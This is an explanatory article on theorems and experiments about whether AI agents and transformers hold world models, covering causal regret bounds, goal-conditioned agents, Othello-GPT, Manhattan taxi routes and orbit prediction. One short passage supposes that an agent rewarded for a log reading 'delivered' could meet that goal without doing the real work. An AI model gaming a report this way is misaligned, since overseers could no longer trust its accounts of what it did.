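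The environment then changes. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or by swapping yes and no. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which change has occurred, but it has to work out the consequences without retraining. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the whole causal network behind the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. If its regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate network. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the weakest causal links may be missing.

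The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot chooses between a ferry worth 0.6 and a bridge worth 1 when clear and 0 when flooded. An observer knows these values and wants to find p, the probability that heavy rain floods the bridge. Let the true value be 0.7. When somebody makes it rain, the bridge is worth only 0.3, so the robot takes the ferry. When somebody makes it rain but also keeps the bridge clear, the robot takes the bridge. Now mix the two, so that the rain takes its natural course with probability q and somebody keeps the bridge clear otherwise. The bridge is then worth 1 − qp, which equals the ferry's 0.6 when

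q = 0.4 / p.

The observer sees the robot switch at about q = 0.57 and calculates that p is 0.7. If a similar test in dry weather gives 0.05, rain must affect flooding, and since a causal network contains no loops, flooding doesn't cause rain. The robot's choices in natural weather would then reveal how often it rains.

A robot that wrongly believed heavy rain always floods the bridge would take the ferry in the rain too, so ordinary rainy days wouldn't expose its error. In the mixed test, it would switch at q = 0.4. For q between 0.4 and 0.57, it would take the ferry when the bridge was better, at a loss of up to 0.12. An observer who tolerated that much regret would miss an error of 0.3 in the robot's estimate of the flood probability.

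Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. A doctor who can judge these patients' risks well without trial and error must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI with the same ability would need the same knowledge. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

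The main weakness of the result is that the agent has to cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment, and hardly any real system faces such a test. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. Their proof also fails for a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment, as Yamin, Deka and colleagues report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

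### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states and unchanging transition probabilities. The agent can see the current state and can reach every state from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals that the agent must meet in order, each either now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also join two or more sequences with "or", and the agent then needs to complete only one of them.

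A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

An observer can use such an agent to estimate P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′:

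1. The observer fixes a number of attempts, N, and a threshold, k.
2. The agent gets an either-or goal. It can start with action a, then try a in state s N times and land in s′ at most k times. Or it can start with a different action, b, make the same N attempts and land in s′ more than k times.
3. The observer notes only the first action, which commits the agent to one side of the bet.
4. The observer raises k from zero until the agent switches to "at most k". If this happens at k*, the estimate of P is k*/N.

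The number of landings follows a binomial distribution, and a perfect agent bets on the likelier side, so it switches at the median, which is close to NP. With 50 attempts and P = 0.3, it switches at 15. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far. It can bet on "at most k" only if that side is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. By Chebyshev's inequality, the estimate is then within √(P(1−P)/(N(1−δ))) of the truth. Since N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1, this gives the theorem's bound on the error:

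|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. The either-or goals are hard for a purely reactive agent because its first action commits it to one alternative before it has seen any results.

### Rare events

The next table gives the bound for a failure rate of δ = 0.1. Depth 101 corresponds to 50 attempts, and depth 10,001 corresponds to 5,000.

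| True probability P | Maximum error at depth 101 | As a multiple of P | Maximum error at depth 10,001 | As a multiple of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.0075 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 4.7 | 0.00047 | 0.47 |

The maximum error shrinks for rarer events, but more slowly than their probability does. At depth 101, the guarantee for a one-in-a-thousand event allows an error nearly five times the event's probability.

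Suppose the bridge collapses once in 1,000 crossings. Fifty crossings will then pass without a collapse about 95 per cent of the time, so a perfect agent bets on "at most k collapses" for every k, including zero. An agent that thought the bridge never collapsed, or that it collapsed once in 100 crossings, would place the same bets.

Ignoring the danger also lowers the agent's competence only slightly, as the theorem measures it. Suppose the goal is 50 safe crossings in a row and the ferry is perfectly safe. A robot that doesn't know about the danger and always uses the bridge will succeed 95 per cent of the time, while a failure rate of 0.1 requires success only 90 per cent of the time. The measure counts a collapse as one missed goal, however many people are on the bridge. If the collapse is permanent, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent can return to every earlier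 state.

A highly competent agent can therefore be badly wrong about the rare disasters that matter most for safety. It may know more than its performance proves, for instance because it has read engineering reports. But someone who wants assurance about a rare danger has to test for that danger specifically or examine the agent's internals.

### Short-sighted agents

In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that pursues only goals it must reach on the next step. Even if the agent is optimal for all of them, its choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for each transition probability.

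In an environment where every action has the same effect, all actions are equally good for every one-step goal. An agent that chose blindly would be optimal, and its choices would be consistent with any outcome probabilities. In other environments, the choices can show a ranking. If an optimal agent picks a over b to reach s′, then a is at least as likely as b to lead there. But the choice doesn't show how likely either is, and an agent needs to know that to decide whether a ten-step plan is worth starting. A perfect record on one-step tasks is therefore weak evidence of a predictive world model, however many tasks there were.

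### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler version of the queries. With a maximum depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the method worked well on average.

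However, all of these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment shows that the queries can recover a model from an agent that has one. It provides no evidence that an agent built without a model will develop one.

For the least experienced agents, deeper queries hardly reduced the error. It still averaged 0.155 at depth 600, because the queries were recovering the agents' own inaccurate models. Richens and colleagues show that whenever an agent acts competently according to its own model, accurate or not, the same method recovers that model to within the same bound. Unlike in Savage's theorem, the observer sets the agent's goals instead of inferring them. So in principle, someone could question the delivery robot this way and discover the false entry in its map without waiting for the ferry to stop.

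None of this shows that an agent uses the model that an observer can recover from it. A huge lookup table could store the right first action for every either-or goal. An observer could calculate P from the table, but the agent never would, and it would have no stored action for a goal that wasn't listed. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they leave open whether the agent uses it for anything, such as planning.

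Being able to reach many goals also doesn't prepare a system for every change in its environment. Suppose a river gauge and a warning lamp always change together within one time step. A robot can plan perfectly well if it knows how the pair will change after each action. But if an engineer disconnects the lamp, the robot also needs to know that the gauge controls the lamp and not the reverse. Richens and colleagues use a two-variable case like this to show that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

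### Agents that cannot see everything

Most real agents see only part of their environment, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that could fail more often could toss a coin at every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, though the bound is looser. Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent needs to be competent only at much simpler goals, each with two alternatives. For these goals the error shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n.

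In the extension to partial observation, even an agent that sees nothing must know the transition probabilities to do well at these goals. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can move at random after its first action, since it has unlimited time and will eventually make all the attempts. Only the first action, a bet that depends on P, has to be right. The agent may then achieve the goal without ever knowing it.

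This works only because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they refer to the agent's observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world, and Cifuentes leaves open how much could be recovered from such an agent. Something similar could happen whenever developers reward an agent for what appears in a report. If a robot's goal is for the log to read "delivered", the robot may achieve this without knowing where the parcels are.

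Yamin and colleagues study agents that see the current state but not which of several sets of rules is in force. Nobody tells such an agent which rules apply, so it has to infer them from experience and remember the answer. Suppose two sets of rules require different actions at the same fork. Yamin and colleagues prove that the contents of a near-optimal agent's memory at the fork must differ between the two cases by at least

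1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g) for each set of rules.

The difference is measured on a scale from 0, for identical distributions of memory contents, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. Here ε is the most value the agent can lose compared with the best policy, ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the fork, γᵗ is the discount for the time taken to reach it, and g is the value lost by a wrong turn. The difference must be at least 0.8 if every near-optimal agent reaches the fork, discounting is negligible, and ε is a tenth of g. Where the same action suits both sets of rules, the theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish them.

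An agent could remember which rules apply without remembering what each action does under them. In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. To show this, they have to assume that the memory contains enough information to predict the value of each action for additional goals, chosen to test one-step predictions. This is a strong assumption, and good performance on the original tasks doesn't imply it.

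They illustrated both theorems in ForkWorld, a small grid with a corridor that leads to a fork. In half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by entering one of the arms. An agent without memory reached the right end in 19 per cent of episodes, worse than the 50 per cent it would have got by always pressing the same button, because it was often still at the fork when time ran out. Three kinds of agent with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent of episodes. When those agents first arrived at the fork, a probe of their internal state identified whether the controls were swapped no better than chance, but when they came back after trying an arm, it was right at least 97 per cent of the time. Reconstructing the effects of actions was harder. For the best of the three, a decoder mispredicted the next state at the fork 17 per cent of the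 time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common outcome.

The experiment demonstrates the idea well but is a poor test of the first theorem. After a wrong turn in ForkWorld, an agent loses only 0.01 of reward for each of the few steps needed to come back, plus a little from discounting, so the theorem covers only agents that lose almost no reward. The agents with memory failed in at least 12 per cent of episodes, far too often for the theorem to apply to them.

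### Competence in patches

The theorems about goals all assume that the agent is competent at every goal of a certain kind. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this assumption is unrealistic. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and bases each action only on its goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate allows. This can happen because small shortfalls compound. For example, an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible at one subgoal falls below 90 per cent when a goal repeats that subgoal 11 times.

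This makes the bound less useful for safety, because a tight guarantee about a rare event requires testing very deep goals, where an imperfect agent is most likely to fail. It doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose bound holds for a fixed depth, and it doesn't cover agents that use their memory of past states.

Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Many tasks depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting a form, so errors elsewhere may do no harm. For each transition, they construct goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent has failure rate δ on those goals, with δ below one half, its choices determine P to within

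1 / (2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P) / (1−2δ).

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.037 when P is 0.5, half the limit that Richens and colleagues obtained. When P is 0.001, it is about 0.0063, which is slightly worse than theirs and more than six times P. Certifying single transitions therefore means that the agent no longer has to be competent everywhere, but rare events remain as hard to certify as before. The algorithm also needs the true value of P to check the agent's answers, so it can certify an agent's knowledge only of transitions that somebody has already measured.

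## Board games, street maps and orbits: good predictions from doubtful models

The theorems about competent agents set a minimum on what an agent's choices must encode, but they don't show what a particular trained network contains. Researchers have studied this in small artificial worlds whose rules they know completely, so they can compare a network's model with the truth. Much of the evidence comes from the board game Othello, the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets. Nearly all the networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models, and they learn only to predict the next token in a sequence. Their predictions became almost perfect in all three worlds, but researchers disagreed about the world models behind them.

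### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on about 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The researchers gave it no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time.

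Li's team then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, labelled about 75 per cent of squares correctly as black, white or empty. Always guessing the most common label would have been right for 62 per cent. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, reached almost 99 per cent, so the team concluded that the network stored the board in some complicated form.

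Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. They trained a linear probe to label each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the perspective of the player about to move, and it reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move, so a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, can't recover the disc's colour from this code. Othello-GPT represented the board accurately, but in unfamiliar terms, like the robot that recorded a bridge only as wheel-turns and combined load numbers.

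The network might not use the board to choose moves, even though a probe can read it from the activations. To test this, Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. In the original study, similar edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't simply have been recalling positions from its training.

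The internal board is very accurate but perhaps not perfect. If a probe classifies 99.6 per cent of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it will get at least one of the 64 squares wrong in more than a fifth of positions. The network also has other ways of finding legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often as the game went on. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler method will often work. Editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the network uses the board and the simpler method at once.

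### One board, many local rules

Othello-GPT can't work out the board by replaying the game from the first move, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. A 2024 analysis of its neurons found many local rules instead. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as a player's if that player has just moved on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This can be wrong, because the move may have captured discs in a different direction, and other rules then have to correct it. Other neurons respond to patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. The 2024 analysis concluded that the network probably relies on a large collection of independent heuristics, though it could not exclude a single compact algorithm.

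Singh and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In the layer where this worked best, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Replacing the rule-like neurons with their trees left the network's accuracy high, while deleting those neurons lowered it sharply.

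Local rules are therefore an important part of the computation, but evidence suggests they are not all of it. More than half of the neurons in that layer did not fit a simple tree. Singh and colleagues also deleted the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, excluding squares near the centre. The probability of the move fell below 1 per cent of its previous value in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the move legal. The deleted neurons clearly mattered, but something else usually kept the probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from one move to the next and do not work by local rules.

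A system can use local rules and still have a world model. An ordinary Othello program would also look like a mass of small local checks if it ran on hardware that did everything at once. Othello-GPT's rules compute a board, and the edits show that this board affects its moves. Local rules do give a reason to expect errors in unusual positions, where one rule misfires and no other rule corrects it.

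In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, every model's preferred move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. After training on a smaller set of real games between people, the rate was 3 to 14 per cent. It rose to between 22 and 37 per cent when those models had to produce two moves in a row.

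To test whether the models had learned the same board, Yuan and Søgaard looked for linear maps that turned one model's activations into another's. The mapped activations were 69 to 97 per cent similar, which they consider strong evidence that the models learn the layout of the board. However, the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each, and those trained on synthetic games made illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time. Two models can be similar because they make the same mistakes, so the comparison is weak evidence that either represents the board accurately. The replication mainly shows that more than one network design can learn to make legal moves almost every time.

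In November 2026, *From States to Dynamics*, by Cao, Hindupur and Ba, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, rather than looking only at its most probable move. Illegal moves come in three kinds: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Averaged over 1,000 games, their combined probability was low but rose as the game went on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. At that stage, a move sampled from the network's probabilities would be illegal about once in 14 tries. The network also often finds its moves before it has the full board in this part of the game. This shortcut may cause some of the errors, but neither study tested that.

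Cao and colleagues also examined the network's activations on games that contained an illegal move. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify the kind of violation, although the network had trained only on legal games. A second method needed no labelled examples and used only how far the activations shifted from move to move. It scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, which is too unreliable for detecting illegal moves.

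### Same state, same continuations

A model can make legal moves while keeping track of almost nothing. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a variant of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

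They derived two stricter tests from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. The theorem is about finite automata, systems with a finite number of states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Suppose a robot patrols a street with five stops, numbered 1 to 5, and starts at stop 1. It can move right (R) or left (L), but not left from stop 1 or right from stop 5.

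The sequences R and RRL both take the robot to stop 2. The robot's possible next moves depend only on where it is, so the same continuations are valid after either sequence. A model that allows RRR after R but not after RRL wrongly distinguishes between two sequences that lead to the same place.

The sequence RR takes the robot to stop 3. Both L and R are valid from stops 2 and 3, so distinguishing these stops requires a longer continuation, such as LL, which is valid from stop 3 but not from stop 2. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that such a continuation exists for any two different states in an automaton with no redundant states.

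Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step in it a probability above 1 per cent. Write L(s) for the set of continuations that the network accepts after sequence s. In the first test, s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, and the network should satisfy

L(s₁) = L(s₂).

In the second test they lead to different states. Let B be the set of continuations that are valid from the first state and not from the second, cut off at the step where the difference appears. The network's recall is the share of B that it accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂:

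recall = |B ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B|.

A matching measure, precision, is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. The sets are too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues sample from them. For the first test, they take 30 continuations that the network accepts after s₁ and count even one rejection after s₂ as failure. This is demanding, because a network that wrongly rejected one continuation in 44 would fail half the time if rejections were independent.

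They applied the tests to two versions of Othello-GPT and to three networks trained on taxi routes. They also forced detours by replacing some of a network's moves with other legal moves during a game or route. The table gives their results in per cent. Its last four columns show the share of complete games or routes that stayed valid at each rate of random detours.

| Training data | Same-state test | Different-state recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
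|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0 | 27 | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Othello, random games | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Taxi, shortest paths with simulated traffic | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Taxi, random walks | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The commonly studied Othello network, trained on random games, passes the test almost perfectly. This is the best behavioural evidence that its many local rules together form a coherent model of the board. The version trained on championship games plays legally until someone interferes, then fails almost at once. Random games cover a wider range of positions than games between strong players, which may explain the difference. But the championship set was also about 180 times smaller, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the variety of the games and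 how much from their number.

### The streets of Manhattan

To train the taxi networks, Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real Manhattan rides, using a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a compass direction for every move. The network trained on shortest paths produced the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

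Its training routes averaged about 40 moves, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move affects at most about a third of rides. About a third failed, which suggests that the network seldom recovered from even one detour. The random-walk network was much more robust. Even when detours replaced three-quarters of its moves, 74 per cent of its routes were valid. The figure was 51 per cent when the experimenters always chose the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

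Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes imply. They collected 6,400 of its routes and used real streets wherever possible, adding a false one only when a route left the true map. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a check, they drew a second map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate as the network's. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network had no coherent map.

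Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk network. They averaged the activations recorded while the taxi was at each intersection to get a characteristic direction for that intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A probe given the network's activations and a legal move also predicted the next intersection correctly in 89 per cent of cases.

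They then tested whether the network used this map. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its real intersection from the network's activations and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. If the network used the map, it should then choose the move that would finish the ride from the new intersection. For 94 per cent of intersections, it did so in more than half of the trials.

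The spaghetti map came from a network that repeatedly lost track of its position. It represents over 4,500 intersections as directions in a space where 244 dimensions hold most of the variation, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the direction for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal at that intersection. This mostly happened on rides far longer than those in training. The median distance was 32 moves in the test rides and 9 in the training data. A network that continues from the wrong position makes a series of related errors, which may be why its map was much messier than the one produced by scattered random errors.

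The same explanation implies that the same-state test largely measured how hard the rest of the ride was. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same place, and the network failed on 94 of them. In all 146 pairs, however, its activations after both routes identified the correct intersection. When the researchers kept the routes but moved the destination further away, the network's score fell from 98 to 17 per cent, although it still had the right position when the continuations began.

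Errors in tracking position do not explain every failure. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but the same-state score rose only from 52 to 69. The map also has some gaps, as the 89 per cent figure shows. Even so, the random-walk network mostly has an accurate model of the streets and an unreliable estimate of its own position. Someone who saw only its outputs could not tell whether the position estimate or the map was wrong.

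The network's errors are often harmless because it tends to represent intersections that allow the same turns with similar directions. If it mistakes one for another, it will often still make a legal move and can recover its position afterwards.

The shortest-path networks look like the real case of good driving with a bad map. With the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 13 per cent of intersections in one network and 17 per cent in the other. Their probe for the next intersection was right 24 per cent of the time in the first network and 12 per cent in the second. Both networks did represent the direction from the taxi to its destination, and this representation affects the moves they choose. Knowing the direction and some of the streets may be enough for ordinary trips, which would help explain why detours so often made the networks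 fail. Their maps may be better than these figures suggest, though, because Vafa and colleagues' probes identified the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Later networks navigate better without necessarily having better maps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network with 48 narrow layers and reports that depth helped much more than width. Its tests excluded rides that required longer planning than the training data. Beckmann and colleagues compared a network of this shape with the large one, which has about 17 times as many parameters. The smaller network lost its place a third as often, although its map was no more accurate. In the 2025 work, also training the network to predict its own next internal state improved the probe for the next intersection from 82 to 95 per cent.

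### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted them very well without the underlying law. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a transformer trained on orbits learns Newton's law.

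Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumed the planet had not moved.

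They invented the inductive bias probe to look for the law behind the predictions. They finetune the whole network (train it further on a new task) and look at how it generalises from a few examples. Despite its name, the probe doesn't involve reading activations. A learner that already represents the true state of the world should use that representation when learning new tasks, much as a chess player who learns a new scoring rule will apply it to positions and not to lists of moves.

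The experimenters start with a mapping φ from each input x to the true state φ(x). They generate many small datasets D in which the answer depends only on the state, and finetune a fresh copy of the network on each. Let m_D(x) be the answer that a finetuned copy gives to a new input. When the answers are yes or no, two scores summarise the result:

respect for state = Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

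separation of states = 1 − Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

The probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. Like the two Myhill-Nerode tests, the scores compare inputs that share a state with inputs that don't, but they measure what a network learns next instead of what it already predicts.

Planetary states are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues used a version of their test that compares the network with a reference learner given direct access to the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

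They next finetuned it to predict gravitational force. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network saw the correct force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment with thousands of solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple learner with access to the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

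A light planet's orbit doesn't depend on its mass, so no network could work out the mass from the orbit, which made the task partly unfair. Vafa and colleagues largely fixed this by including two correct forces from every test orbit in the finetuning data, after which only the distance still varied. But the five formulas may not be laws that the network contains. The software will fit some formula to any set of poor predictions, and nobody found these formulas inside the network.

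Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt described the planet and its sun but called the force values only "outcomes", so a model had to infer that they were forces. The experiment therefore tested whether a model applies Newton's law of gravitation, which it could easily state. The result comes from only five solar systems, and it is weak evidence about current models because all three tested date from the first half of 2025.

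### From ellipses to forces

In their ICML paper *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the failure came from how the orbit network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. These tokens don't show which bins are close together, so the network has to learn this during training.

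The network had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of the tokens explained 86 per cent of the variation in position. On a map 100 astronomical units wide, this leaves a typical error of about 11 units, each equal to the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate gravity. This is plausible but not proved, because the same network predicts positions extremely well, so its later layers must recover much more precise information than this readout shows.

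Liu and colleagues made three changes to the training:

1. They gave the network continuous coordinates in place of tokens, so that nearby places had similar inputs from the start.
2. They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.
3. They varied how many past positions the network could see.

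The first two changes produced accurate orbits but not Newton's law. With 100 past positions available, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, this reversed, and the force became readable with an R² of about 0.999. A short calculation shows why two positions are enough. Over a small time step Δt, Newton's laws give

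r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t),

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, but it can calculate the bend.

This result shows that transformers can learn a representation of gravitational force from orbits. However, the problem was easier than the one Vafa and colleagues set. Every orbit had the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the suns in the 2025 study varied tenfold in mass. Limiting the network to two positions also built in a substantial piece of Newtonian mechanics, the fact that two positions are enough to predict the next. By the formula above, the acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of the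 predicted position and the two known ones, so its components should be present in any network that predicts well from two positions. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their network could use the force in a new task, the test that the original network failed.

The network with the longer memory, which fitted ellipses, also predicted orbits more accurately, because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise. Training for accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore favour Kepler's model over Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training, such as a planet meeting a second star.

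### Whether failure to reuse a model proves its absence

Finetuning changes a network and favours whatever solves the new task soonest. A network might contain an accurate world model and still fail the inductive bias probe, because a few hundred training steps didn't connect that model to the new answers. The failure would then show only that the model is hard to reuse.

Othello provides good evidence for this objection. Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games, similar to Othello-GPT but larger. It scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. For distinguishing different boards, it scored 0.62 and the untrained one scored 0.84. By these scores, the network had learned nothing reusable about the board from its training on Othello. Yet researchers using probes and edits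 had already found that Othello-GPT represents the board accurately and uses that representation to predict moves.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by finetuning both transformers on three questions about the board. The one trained on Othello did better on all three.

| Question | No Othello training (% correct) | Othello training (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4 | 95.6 |
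| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7 | 99.6 |

The network had therefore learned something about the board that it could reuse. The results may differ because of the tasks. In the inductive bias probe, each board gets a random yes or no label and the network sees only 100 examples, which do little to make it treat the whole board as the relevant unit. Disc counts depend on the squares in a simple way, so a network that stores each square separately can work them out easily.

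Vafa and colleagues offer another explanation, which fits how the taxi network's map is arranged. The Othello transformer was more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if they allowed the same legal moves. When they finetuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, the result often had some squares wrong but the correct set of legal moves. Training on next moves rewards a network for representing the differences between boards that affect those moves, and the network may represent other differences less firmly or in a form that is harder to reuse.

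The evidence that the orbit network lacks a law of gravity is stronger, though still incomplete. The network failed on random tasks and on force, which is a simple function of the state, and the linear readout found only a rough map of space in its tokens. But nobody has searched its later layers for a force or an ellipse as thoroughly as Beckmann and colleagues searched the taxi network. If the network fits ellipses, as the long-memory networks do, its model is accurate for planets around a single sun but contains no general law of gravity.

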